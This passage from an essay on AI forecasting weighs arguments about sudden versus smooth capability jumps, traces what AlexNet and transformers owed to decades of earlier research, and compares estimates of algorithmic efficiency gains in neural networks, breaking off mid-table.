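Both sides regard human evolution as the most important precedent for a sudden jump. Chimpanzees share most of our biology but have made no progress toward reaching the moon. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have produced an ability that extends to nuclear physics and spaceships, even though our ancestors were not selected for either.

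Christiano replies that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was a side effect. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find useful systems of intermediate ability along the way, the equivalent of a useful chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answers that this explains how AI might differ from evolution but doesn't show that it will. Nobody has described the intermediate system or explained why AI would stay at that level for years.

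That is a reasonable complaint against anyone who treats smooth progress as certain, but the evolutionary case is also a weak guide. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of these arguments by the research group AI Impacts, suggests that people may outdo apes largely because language lets them share inventions; no one could get to the moon alone. If so, a modest difference between individual brains became a huge difference in results because thousands of generations added to what their ancestors knew. An AI that starts with human writings might not repeat that jump.

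Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that human and chimpanzee brains contain the same main structures, that ours are three or four times larger, and that we have no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew bigger and better in small steps, and this was enough to open a huge gap between us and chimpanzees. Perhaps one factor made the difference, or perhaps many all had to become good enough before the whole system worked.

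If brain size was the crucial factor, AI has already had plenty of chances to repeat the jump. The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives 1.5 billion adjustable weights for the language model GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, an increase of about 1,200 times in four years, or roughly five fourfold steps. The models improved a great deal, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI has not yet got "all the way". A defender of the threshold view can say that the threshold lies at a larger size, or that some other factor, such as long-term memory, is still holding the models back. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know how far away the thresholds are.

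Their evolutionary story also supports the view that early work counts, because the last small change acted on a brain that could already do a great deal. The same is true of Deutsch's comparison between people and apes.

### Why large payoffs might still arrive smoothly

A threshold in usefulness can turn steady technical progress into a sudden gain. For example, slightly better boats may suddenly allow sailors to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds that value for money may not jump even then. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at 500 metres a second is a hundred times more valuable than one that is slightly slower, and today's guns reach only 100. Manufacturers who know this will spend far more to reach 500, so the new gun will be much better but also much more expensive. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent, since they were an enormous leap in explosive power for their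 weight but not clearly in explosive power for their price.

The answer works only if people know roughly where the threshold is and believe that they can reach it. In AI they mostly don't, and a company that doesn't know what lies past the next improvement can't spend in proportion to it. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that a half-finished general AI is like half a word processor, which can't be used to write half a letter. It replies that people are imperfect general intelligences and still very useful. This shows that a mind with faults can be useful, but Goertzel's argument is about minds that are unfinished.

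In that review, AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump convincing. It estimated that large jumps in technology are extremely rare, though it had not finished counting them.

### How often technology jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to fall well outside it.

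The group examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and five of those events are especially relevant to how earlier work leads to a jump.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
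| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The 32% is too high to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these would still count as big jumps after a closer look, which gives 4 in 50, and thought even that might be too high.

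Katja Grace, who worked on the AI Impacts study, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not very common. This favours people who expect jumps and weakens the earlier AI Impacts review, which had relied on jumps being rare. But large robust jumps accounted on average for only 14% of the total progress in a trend, and for 38% in trends that had at least one, so even in those trends most of the progress came in smaller steps.

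Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Measuring in years also makes jumps harder to find in a field that improves quickly. If performance doubles every year, a result has to be about a thousand times better than expected to count as ten years early.

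### What came before the jumps

The 1919 flight shows how years of steady work can look like a single leap. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years designers improved both speed and range without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, roughly four times as fast as the best liner.

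Whether progress counts as latent depends partly on which measure people watch. Judged by the record for crossing the Atlantic, aviation would have seemed fruitless until June 1919, while shipbuilding would have seemed impressive because liners had been getting faster for about eighty years. None of the shipbuilders' improvements helped a plane to cross, however, and aviation's progress was visible all along in how far planes could fly.

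The transatlantic telegraph is even closer to the bridge with one span missing. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. Grace attributes most of the eight-year delay before the next working cable to a lack of support. In 1865 a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when it broke and the end sank. Measured by messages sent, that voyage achieved nothing. The following year the crew of the *Great Eastern* laid a complete cable, then recovered the lost end of the old one and used the thousand miles already on the seabed to complete a second.

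Nuclear weapons and superconductors give more support to the view that a missing idea matters most. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Chemical explosives triggered the bomb, but most of what it needed came from nuclear physics, which had played no part in the earlier improvements. In superconductor research, a well-regarded theory seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a related material reached over 90 kelvin the next year.

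A jump does not show that all earlier work was useful, either. Some of it, like the work on ever larger Roman numerals, belongs to a method that the jump replaces. The size of the jump doesn't show which work was useful, so people have to trace what the new machine used. A funder in 1918 could have forecast the jump from aeroplanes, because she knew how wide the Atlantic was and could watch their range increasing. Grace thinks an observer could likewise have forecast the jump from intercontinental missiles, since a missile needs a certain speed to travel that far and rockets were getting faster. With general AI, researchers can plot many things that are increasing, but nobody has been able to say how much of any of them is enough.

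## What neural networks owed to the decades before they worked

Neural networks looked like a failure for decades and then succeeded. Researchers built the first ones that could learn in the 1950s, most of the field had given up on them by the early 1970s, and today's leading language models are all neural networks. The history is well recorded, so anyone can date the parts of a successful network, find out who funded them and ask whether the network would work without them. If the early researchers lacked only faster computers, the ideas people had in the meantime should matter little.

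### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, called the activation function, to the total. One common rule leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each point in the picture and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

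Training starts with random weights. The program shows the network an example, compares its output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The hard part is working out which way to change a weight in an early layer, because that weight affects the output only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates this by starting at the output and going back through the layers.

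Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5, giving 1 at a middle unit, and then multiplies that by a weight of 3, giving an output of 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4.

1. The slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so raising the output reduces the error.
2. The later weight multiplies a 1, so its slope is −4 × 1 = −4.
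3. The middle unit affects the output through a weight of 3, so its slope is −4 × 3 = −12. The early weight multiplies an input of 2, so its slope is −12 × 2 = −24.

If the program subtracts a hundredth of each weight's slope from that weight, the weights become 0.74 and 3.04. The output rises from 3 to about 4.5, and the squared error falls from 4 to about 0.25.

Multiplying slopes like this is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz published in 1676. Backpropagation applies it efficiently to a large network, finding all the slopes in one backward pass. That pass takes about as much computation as one forward run, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure each slope would take 60 million runs per example for a network with 60 million weights.

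### From the perceptron to the digit readers

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in 1958 with money from the US Navy. The machine's weights were motor-driven electrical dials, and only one of its layers learned. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, cites the dials to support his view that the history of neural networks is "inextricable from hardware".

A single layer of weights can't do some simple tasks. Suppose a unit switches on when the weighted sum of its two inputs is above a cut-off *c*, and it should be on only when exactly one input is on. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *c* is at least 0. Either input alone must switch the unit on, so each weight must be greater than *c*. The two weights then add up to more than 2*c*, which is at least *c*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on. A middle layer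 solves the problem, because one middle unit can detect that at least one input is on and another can cancel its signal when both are.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about limits like this one. According to IISc's *The Perceptron*, the book caused a long break in neural-network research and a loss of funding, which Rosenblatt's death in 1971 made worse. Researchers could see that more layers would help, but few knew how to train them. Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) calls the training problem the field's "reverse salient", the part of an advance that lags behind and holds up the rest.

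A few people did know how to train networks of many layers. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, with a method in 1965. Shun-ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all the layers together in 1967 and tried it on a five-layer network with two trainable layers. Computing then cost billions of times more than it does now. Schmidhuber admits an apparent conflict of interest, since his own laboratory has claims to priority, but he credits other people here.

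The revival of neural networks came from outside AI. It began among cognitive scientists in San Diego, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which Hsu says they had rediscovered, could train a network to form useful middle layers.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories then trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. The 1989 version had fewer than 10,000 weights. It learned from 7,291 small images in three days on a workstation and misread 5% of the test digits. According to Wikipedia, a 1990 version misread 1% when allowed to reject about 9% of the digits. The 1989 network was the kind of slow, small demonstration that McCarthy had demanded from Moravec, and it came 23 years before the method became famous.

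Most researchers still preferred other ways of learning from examples, especially support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two groups of examples. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title was a good way to have it rejected. But LeCun (2006) reported that networks like his already beat support vector methods at reading handwriting, detecting faces and recognising objects. He also wrote that nobody had solved the problem of training networks with many layers.

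### AlexNet

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, working in Toronto, changed most people's minds about neural networks. They entered a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Their entry, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the winning entry averaged seven networks, including two trained on extra photographs, but that even one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%.

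AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's 1989 network, and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 165 times as many examples. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

Its main parts had very different origins.

| Ingredient | Date | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|
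| Convolution | 1979; combined with backpropagation in 1989 | A Japanese broadcaster's laboratory, using ideas from neuroscience; then AT&T |
| Backpropagation | 1970; widely used in networks from 1986 | A Finnish university, as numerical analysis; then American cognitive science |
| Activation function | 1969; revived in 2010 | The same Japanese laboratory; then neural-network research in Toronto |
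| Dropout | 2012, with a forerunner around 1990 | Neural-network research in Toronto |
| Graphics processors | 1970s; much easier to program from 2007 | Mostly people who bought video games |
| ImageNet | 2006 to 2009 | AI research, with photographs from the web |
| WordNet | From 1985 | Psychology and linguistics at Princeton, at first with US Navy money |

Convolution, which uses the same small detector at every position in a picture, came from studies of animal brains. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and others that respond to an edge even when it moves slightly. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network modeled on these cells in 1979, and LeCun's group later trained one with backpropagation.

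Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example. This keeps units from relying on particular other units, so the network is less likely to memorise its examples.

Fei-Fei Li wanted ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to include pictures for every noun in English. She took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and paid people on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs to label the pictures. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that many people doubted so many images would help, that the project strained her research budget, and that ImageNet received little attention for the first couple of years after its release.

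Consumers supplied the computing power that neural networks needed. Most of the rest came from research, but hardly any of it from projects that set out to build a general AI. Numerical analysts wanted to control rounding errors, psychologists wanted to understand how people store words, and AT&T had a commercial interest in machines that read. The table is therefore good evidence that many kinds of research accumulate, but weaker evidence for funding general AI in particular.

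### Old ideas that nobody was using

Listing the earliest dates also makes early work look more useful than it was. Seppo Linnainmaa published backpropagation in 1970 without mentioning neural networks. If the researchers of 1986 rederived it independently, his thesis may not have hastened their result. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly credit their activation function to a paper Hinton co-wrote in 2010, not to Fukushima's work of 1969. Latent progress helps only if somebody later uses it or would have needed longer without it.

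In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) sees no continuous path from Babbage's designs to the modern computer, because others had to rediscover his main ideas a century later. The path from Hubel and Wiesel through Fukushima and LeCun to AlexNet has no such gap, so in this case early research contributed to later progress, as its defenders say it does.

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Schmidhuber, traces backpropagation to engineers working on control problems around 1960 and to a simplified derivation by Stuart Dreyfus in 1962. Stuart, the brother of AI's best-known critic, Hubert Dreyfus, also compared AI to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon.

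### Which parts AlexNet needed

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of their network by training versions without them. The activation function made the biggest difference to speed. In a smaller test, a network that used it learned six times as fast as one with the older, smoother function. They say they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Spreading a bigger network over two graphics cards reduced the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Evening out the responses of neighbouring detectors reduced it by another 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarises nearby points reduced it by 0.3.

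A single AlexNet was eight points ahead of the runner-up, so it could have lost any one of these improvements and still won easily. In Goertzel and Wigmore's imagined system, by contrast, each missing part ruins the performance of the rest. But removing backpropagation, the labelled photographs or the fast processors would have left nothing like AlexNet. Hooker describes successes like this with the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark about happy families, which holds that an enterprise fails if any one of several requirements is missing. AlexNet had a few such requirements, and many other parts that each improved it slightly.

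That mixture could explain why neural networks were underrated for so long. Someone who improved one of the optional parts in 1995 could measure the gain on handwritten digits, but nobody could measure how much closer the field was to recognising photographs, because two of the essential requirements were still missing.

### The transformer and the first language models

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Its central part is attention, which sets how much the network draws on every other word when processing a given word. Attention came from research on machine translation at the University of Montreal in 2014. Transformers also use residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train by adding a layer's input to its output. Vision researchers at Microsoft popularised these in 2015, though Schmidhuber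 traces their roots to his own group's work in 1991. In *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2020) says that his laboratory in Munich published many of the field's important ideas within twelve months in 1990 and 1991.

Other components were older or came from elsewhere. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories studied how well one can predict the next letter of English text, and speech researchers at IBM later built statistical programs that predicted words. The usual way of splitting rare words into pieces adapts a data-compression method from 1994. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 unpublished books in 2018 and GPT-2 on about eight million web pages the next year. Authors and internet users had written this text for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

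The important difference from AlexNet is the hardware. By 2017 companies, including Google, were designing chips for neural networks. Gamers had paid for the processors that made AlexNet possible, but AlexNet's success helped create a market for faster ones. After 2012, it makes much less sense to treat computing power as an outside development that AI researchers wait for.

### Was computing power the real limit?

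The best evidence that it was comes from an experiment two years before AlexNet. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether the more complicated methods of the previous decade were necessary. They used plain networks without convolution, with two to nine middle layers and up to 12 million weights, and trained them with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than a standard processor.

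The best single network built by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The previous records were 39 and 40 errors, set by more elaborate systems. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), they reduced the errors to 31 by combining several plain networks.

Cireşan and colleagues' best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card, and would have taken about six months without one. Apparently nobody had previously trained a big, plain deep network for long enough, and most researchers had concluded that such networks didn't work. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that faster hardware might matter more than advances in algorithms and software, though they expected the most successful future methods to combine both.

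If AlexNet's two graphics cards gave the same 40-fold gain, training it on an ordinary processor of the time would have taken about seven months. Cireşan and colleagues thought the processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so one run on such a machine would have taken about 12 years. This estimate is rough because the two projects used different cards and programs, but Krizhevsky spent a year changing and retraining the network, which would have been impossible on a 1990s processor.

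The digit result depended on altered training images as well as old mathematics and a new card. The program rotated, stretched and warped the images so that the network trained on a slightly different version of each digit in every round. The warping method came from a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard and colleagues, who had used it with a convolutional network to reach 40 errors. Simard's group did this without graphics cards, so for this task a good idea about pictures had helped nearly as much as a 40-fold increase in speed.

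Convolution saved much more calculation on large photographs. AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 units, each of which looks at a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. If every unit looked at the whole picture's 150,528 numbers, the layer would need about 415 times as much calculation. It would also need nearly 44 billion weights instead of about 35,000, because convolution lets units at different positions share weights. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since nobody would design such a layer, but it shows why Cireşan's plain networks were not a practical way to win in 2012.

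Research after 1989 also improved networks that stayed small. A reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network, which uses similar images because the originals are lost, misreads 82 of 2,007 test digits. Newer training methods reduce the errors to 32 without adding weights, though training takes about four times as long. With the old methods but seven times as many training examples, the network makes 54 errors.

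Hooker argues that even good ideas may have to wait for suitable hardware and software. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks need to multiply huge tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were badly suited to this because they fetch data from memory through one narrow channel. The special parallel machines of the 1980s mostly suited programs that manipulate logical rules, as did LISP and Prolog, the standard languages of AI. Hooker thinks most of the ideas needed for deep networks were in place by 1989, and she blames much of the long delay that followed on the wrong hardware. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics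 processors.

Her argument supports Moravec on timing, but she does not treat the early work as wasted. If the ideas of 1989 were good and only the machines were missing, the researchers who had those ideas were making latent progress. A comment on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* says that networks on special chips twenty years earlier would probably have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. This is some reason to think that AlexNet would not have arrived by 1995 even if more people had been persuaded to believe in neural networks in 1990.

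Hooker admits that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This means nobody knows which ideas failed on their merits. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers may be holding back text diffusion, an alternative that might be better in the long run.

In 1989, neural networks lacked labelled data as well as hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in a later prologue to their paper that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. Even with a graphics card, researchers in 2005 could not have trained a network on a million labelled photographs, because no such collection existed. On this evidence, computing power was the main limit for most of the period, with labelled data close behind. Missing ideas mattered least after 1989,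 though they had mattered a great deal before then.

### What researchers threw away

The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition used hand-designed features, such as descriptions of the edges in a small patch of an image. Within a year or two most vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and features that had taken years of skilled work to develop fell out of use, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

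AlexNet learned some of what those researchers already knew, which showed that they had been right about it. The detectors in its first layer came to respond to edges at various angles and to patches of colour, although nobody had programmed them to. The hand-built versions had been sensible but unnecessary. Other earlier work remained useful. Researchers soon combined AlexNet's design with an older method of proposing regions likely to contain something, so that they could find objects within a picture. Vision researchers had also made a practice of testing programs on shared collections of photographs, and AlexNet's victory would have convinced fewer people without it.

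Less survived from rule-based language systems. A transformer has no built-in grammar rules or dictionary of meanings. But the old field of machine translation left collections of translated texts and ways of scoring translations, and the transformer's designers used both to show that it worked. LeCun's group even wrote the program for its 1989 network in LISP.

Of the older projects that neural network researchers later used, WordNet is the most interesting because it resembles Cyc. People built it by hand over many years to capture what humans know about words. It never became a mind, and its makers did not expect it to. Li used it as a list of things to collect pictures of. Neither Lenat's views nor Sutton's would have led anyone to expect that hand-built knowledge would help to train a system that learns from examples. This was luck, however, because a funder in 1985 could not have chosen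 WordNet for its future use in image recognition.

### If research had stopped in 1970

Suppose AI and neural network researchers had stopped work in 1970 and started again in 2012 with that year's computers, while other sciences and industries carried on. How long would they have taken to build AlexNet? What follows is inference, and the numbers are guesses.

These researchers could still have read about the perceptron, the Soviet and Japanese work on deep networks, Hubel and Wiesel's research on cells in the visual cortex, and Fukushima's activation function. Psychologists would still have built WordNet, and gamers would have paid for graphics cards. But there would have been no convolutional networks or ImageNet, and nobody would have had practical experience of training large networks.

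| What they would need | Evidence about how hard it is | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in networks | Several people found the method separately between 1960 and 1986 | 1 to 2 years |
| Convolutional networks | The biology was known by 1962, but the first trained by backpropagation dates from 1989 | 1 to 3 years |
| Ways of training large networks well | Took from 1986 to 2012, mostly on slow machines | 2 to 4 years |
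| A large labelled collection | ImageNet took three years | 3 years |

These guesses add up to four to nine years if one team collected photographs while others worked on the networks, or seven to twelve if nobody thought of collecting them until the networks worked. The actual work took 42 years, so most of that time would have gone to waiting for machines, following other approaches or experimenting slowly.

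The main reason for a low estimate of what neural networks owed to the earlier decades is that fast computers make ideas easier to find. LeCun's small network needed three days of training in 1989. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues could train a network with over a thousand times as many weights to below 1% error in under two hours. A researcher who can test several ideas in a morning soon finds out which ones work. Useful ideas also tend to occur to several people once conditions are right. In an annotated list of important papers, Bau Lab describes three groups who realized in 1987 and 1988 that a network should often compute the logarithms of probabilities.

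The total could easily be too low, because it assumes the researchers would have chosen neural networks. In 1970 the field's most respected figures had just published a book about what perceptrons could not do, and most AI research concerned logic and rules. A generation resuming the research of 1970 with powerful computers might have spent ten years building enormous expert systems first. In that case, stopping would have delayed AlexNet by about twenty years, and the lost research would have been useful mainly for showing which approaches to avoid.

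Stopping later would have delayed AlexNet less. If researchers had stopped in 1990 and started again in 2012, they would already have had convolutional networks that could read handwriting. They would still have needed ImageNet, the revived activation function, dropout and programs that ran well on graphics cards. The same kind of guess puts the delay at three to six years. That range overlaps with the four to nine years for stopping in 1970, so these guesses are too rough to show whether work before or after 1990 did more to speed up AlexNet's arrival.

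None of these estimates accounts for the people who kept the research going. Hinton helped revive backpropagation in 1986 and was still working on neural networks when Sutskever and Krizhevsky became his students. Sutskever believed that a bigger network with more data would do better, and he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. If research had stopped, two students with the same graphics cards would have had to discover the method themselves and find a reason to spend a year on it.

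## How much better methods have contributed, and when the gain shows

By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with about one forty-fourth of the computing that Krizhevsky had used in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found this by counting the calculations that later networks needed to reach that accuracy. Because they counted calculations rather than hours or dollars, the figure excludes gains from faster chips. A single number like this may not fully describe what research adds, because the gain from a better method may depend on how much computing people use with it, and some methods may show no gain until people use a great deal of computing.

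### Counting calculations

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking the least computing needed to reach it. Suppose a network needed 1,000 units of computing to reach a certain score in 2015, and a better-designed one needed 100 in 2018. Methods would have improved tenfold. If the gain is the same at every scale, as most estimates assume, a laboratory that still uses 1,000 units can now train a network that would have taken 10,000 units with the old design.

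Katja Grace made similar comparisons in 2013 for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. As Hernandez and Brown report, she found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps. She thought her figures were probably optimistic, since people prefer to measure problems on which progress is fast. In neural networks, better methods contributed more than hardware. They produced the 44-fold gain in seven years, while chips improve about 11-fold in that time if their power doubles every two years.

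Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated contribution of better methods depends on the level of performance chosen. An old network can reach an easy level with a little more computing, so better methods seem to matter little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level, in which case methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

### From three times a year to sixty

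The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing needed to predict text equally well halves about every 8.4 months. Methods therefore become nearly three times as efficient each year. By this estimate, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

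Their calculation assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with better methods also tend to have more computing, which makes the two hard to separate. He thought the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

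A later estimate of the gain from better methods is about six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale of capability. To work out how much a model gains from extra computing alone, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same methods and data and differ in the computing used to train them.

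Better methods contributed an estimated factor of 4 a year based on the LLaMA 2 family, and 20 based on the LLaMA 3.1 family. The second estimate is higher because the LLaMA 3.1 models gained less from extra computing, so more of the industry's improvement is attributed to methods. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from a factor of 1 a year, which would mean no progress, to 50.

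*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches that level. For each level of a combined benchmark score, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, while an average weighted toward the levels he trusted was nearly 60-fold.

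At one of Scher's levels, the rate was about 30,000 times a year. Grok 3, from xAI, was the first model to reach that level, and it took a great deal of computing. About a week later, Anthropic released a model that apparently needed much less. Scher acknowledges that nobody had improved methods that much in a week. When he left out Grok 3 and another very large model, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. His overall guess was 20 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 200.

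Catching up is easier partly because followers can train on the leader's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its performance for about 3% of the computing. This training was possible only because BERT already existed. Catch-up rates show how fast the computing needed for a known ability falls, so they are a poor guide to how fast researchers are approaching an ability that no system has.

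Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, lists three figures of about three or four times a year: the pre-training estimate, a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the prices companies charge for using their models. There is no strong reason to expect these to measure the same quantity.

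Ho's own best guess is now a tenfold gain per year, roughly, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. He adds that his guess might be different on another day.

### Taking a language model apart

If methods became 22,000 times as efficient in eleven years, it should be possible to list the improvements that account for the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to predict text equally well.

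Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of marking word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. Changing how the training program adjusts the size of its steps improved efficiency by less than 5%. The most helpful rearrangement of the network was to even out the signals before each main calculation instead of after it, which made training 1.87 times as efficient.

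The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. Four of the changes should have made training 3.55 times as efficient if their effects multiplied, but replacing all four at once showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and a tester would then give the modern engine too much credit.

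This is a mild case of what Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind, since the parts work best with others designed to match them. But all four parts together improved efficiency by only a third, and a network without them still worked.

The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in order and keeps a running summary. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. They added a factor of 2 from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each word. Better data contributed a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into pieces a factor of 1.6. These gains multiply to about 76, so the estimated 22,000-fold gain is about 290 times larger than the improvements they could find.

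They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage was scale-dependent, growing with the amount of computing used. They extended the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer gave a 352-fold gain in computing efficiency.

Another scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing computing between a bigger network and more text. With ten times as much computing, the old rule made the network about 5.4 times as large and used 1.9 times as much text. The new rule, called Chinchilla scaling, made the network 2.8 times as large and used 3.5 times as much text. At the scale of 2023, this gave a further gain of 3.7 times, compared with 2.6 times for all the scale-independent improvements together.

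Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from better methods at about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Because the gains multiply, they measure each change's share in orders of magnitude. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%. Their total and the earlier estimate still differ by a factor of 6.5.

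The total is uncertain, and in the paper's first version it was 6,930, about twice as high. The 2023 figure is an extrapolation to about 10²² calculations from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the lines stay fixed where the researchers had data, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each of these versions, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

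### How a better method can look worse

A scale-dependent improvement can go unnoticed. Suppose an old method has an error of *C*^−0.10, where *C* is the amount of computing used, and a new method has an error of 2*C*^−0.15. The factor of 2 gives the new method a higher error when *C* is small, but its error falls faster as *C* grows.

| Computing used | Old method's error | New method's error | Computing the old method needs to match the new one |
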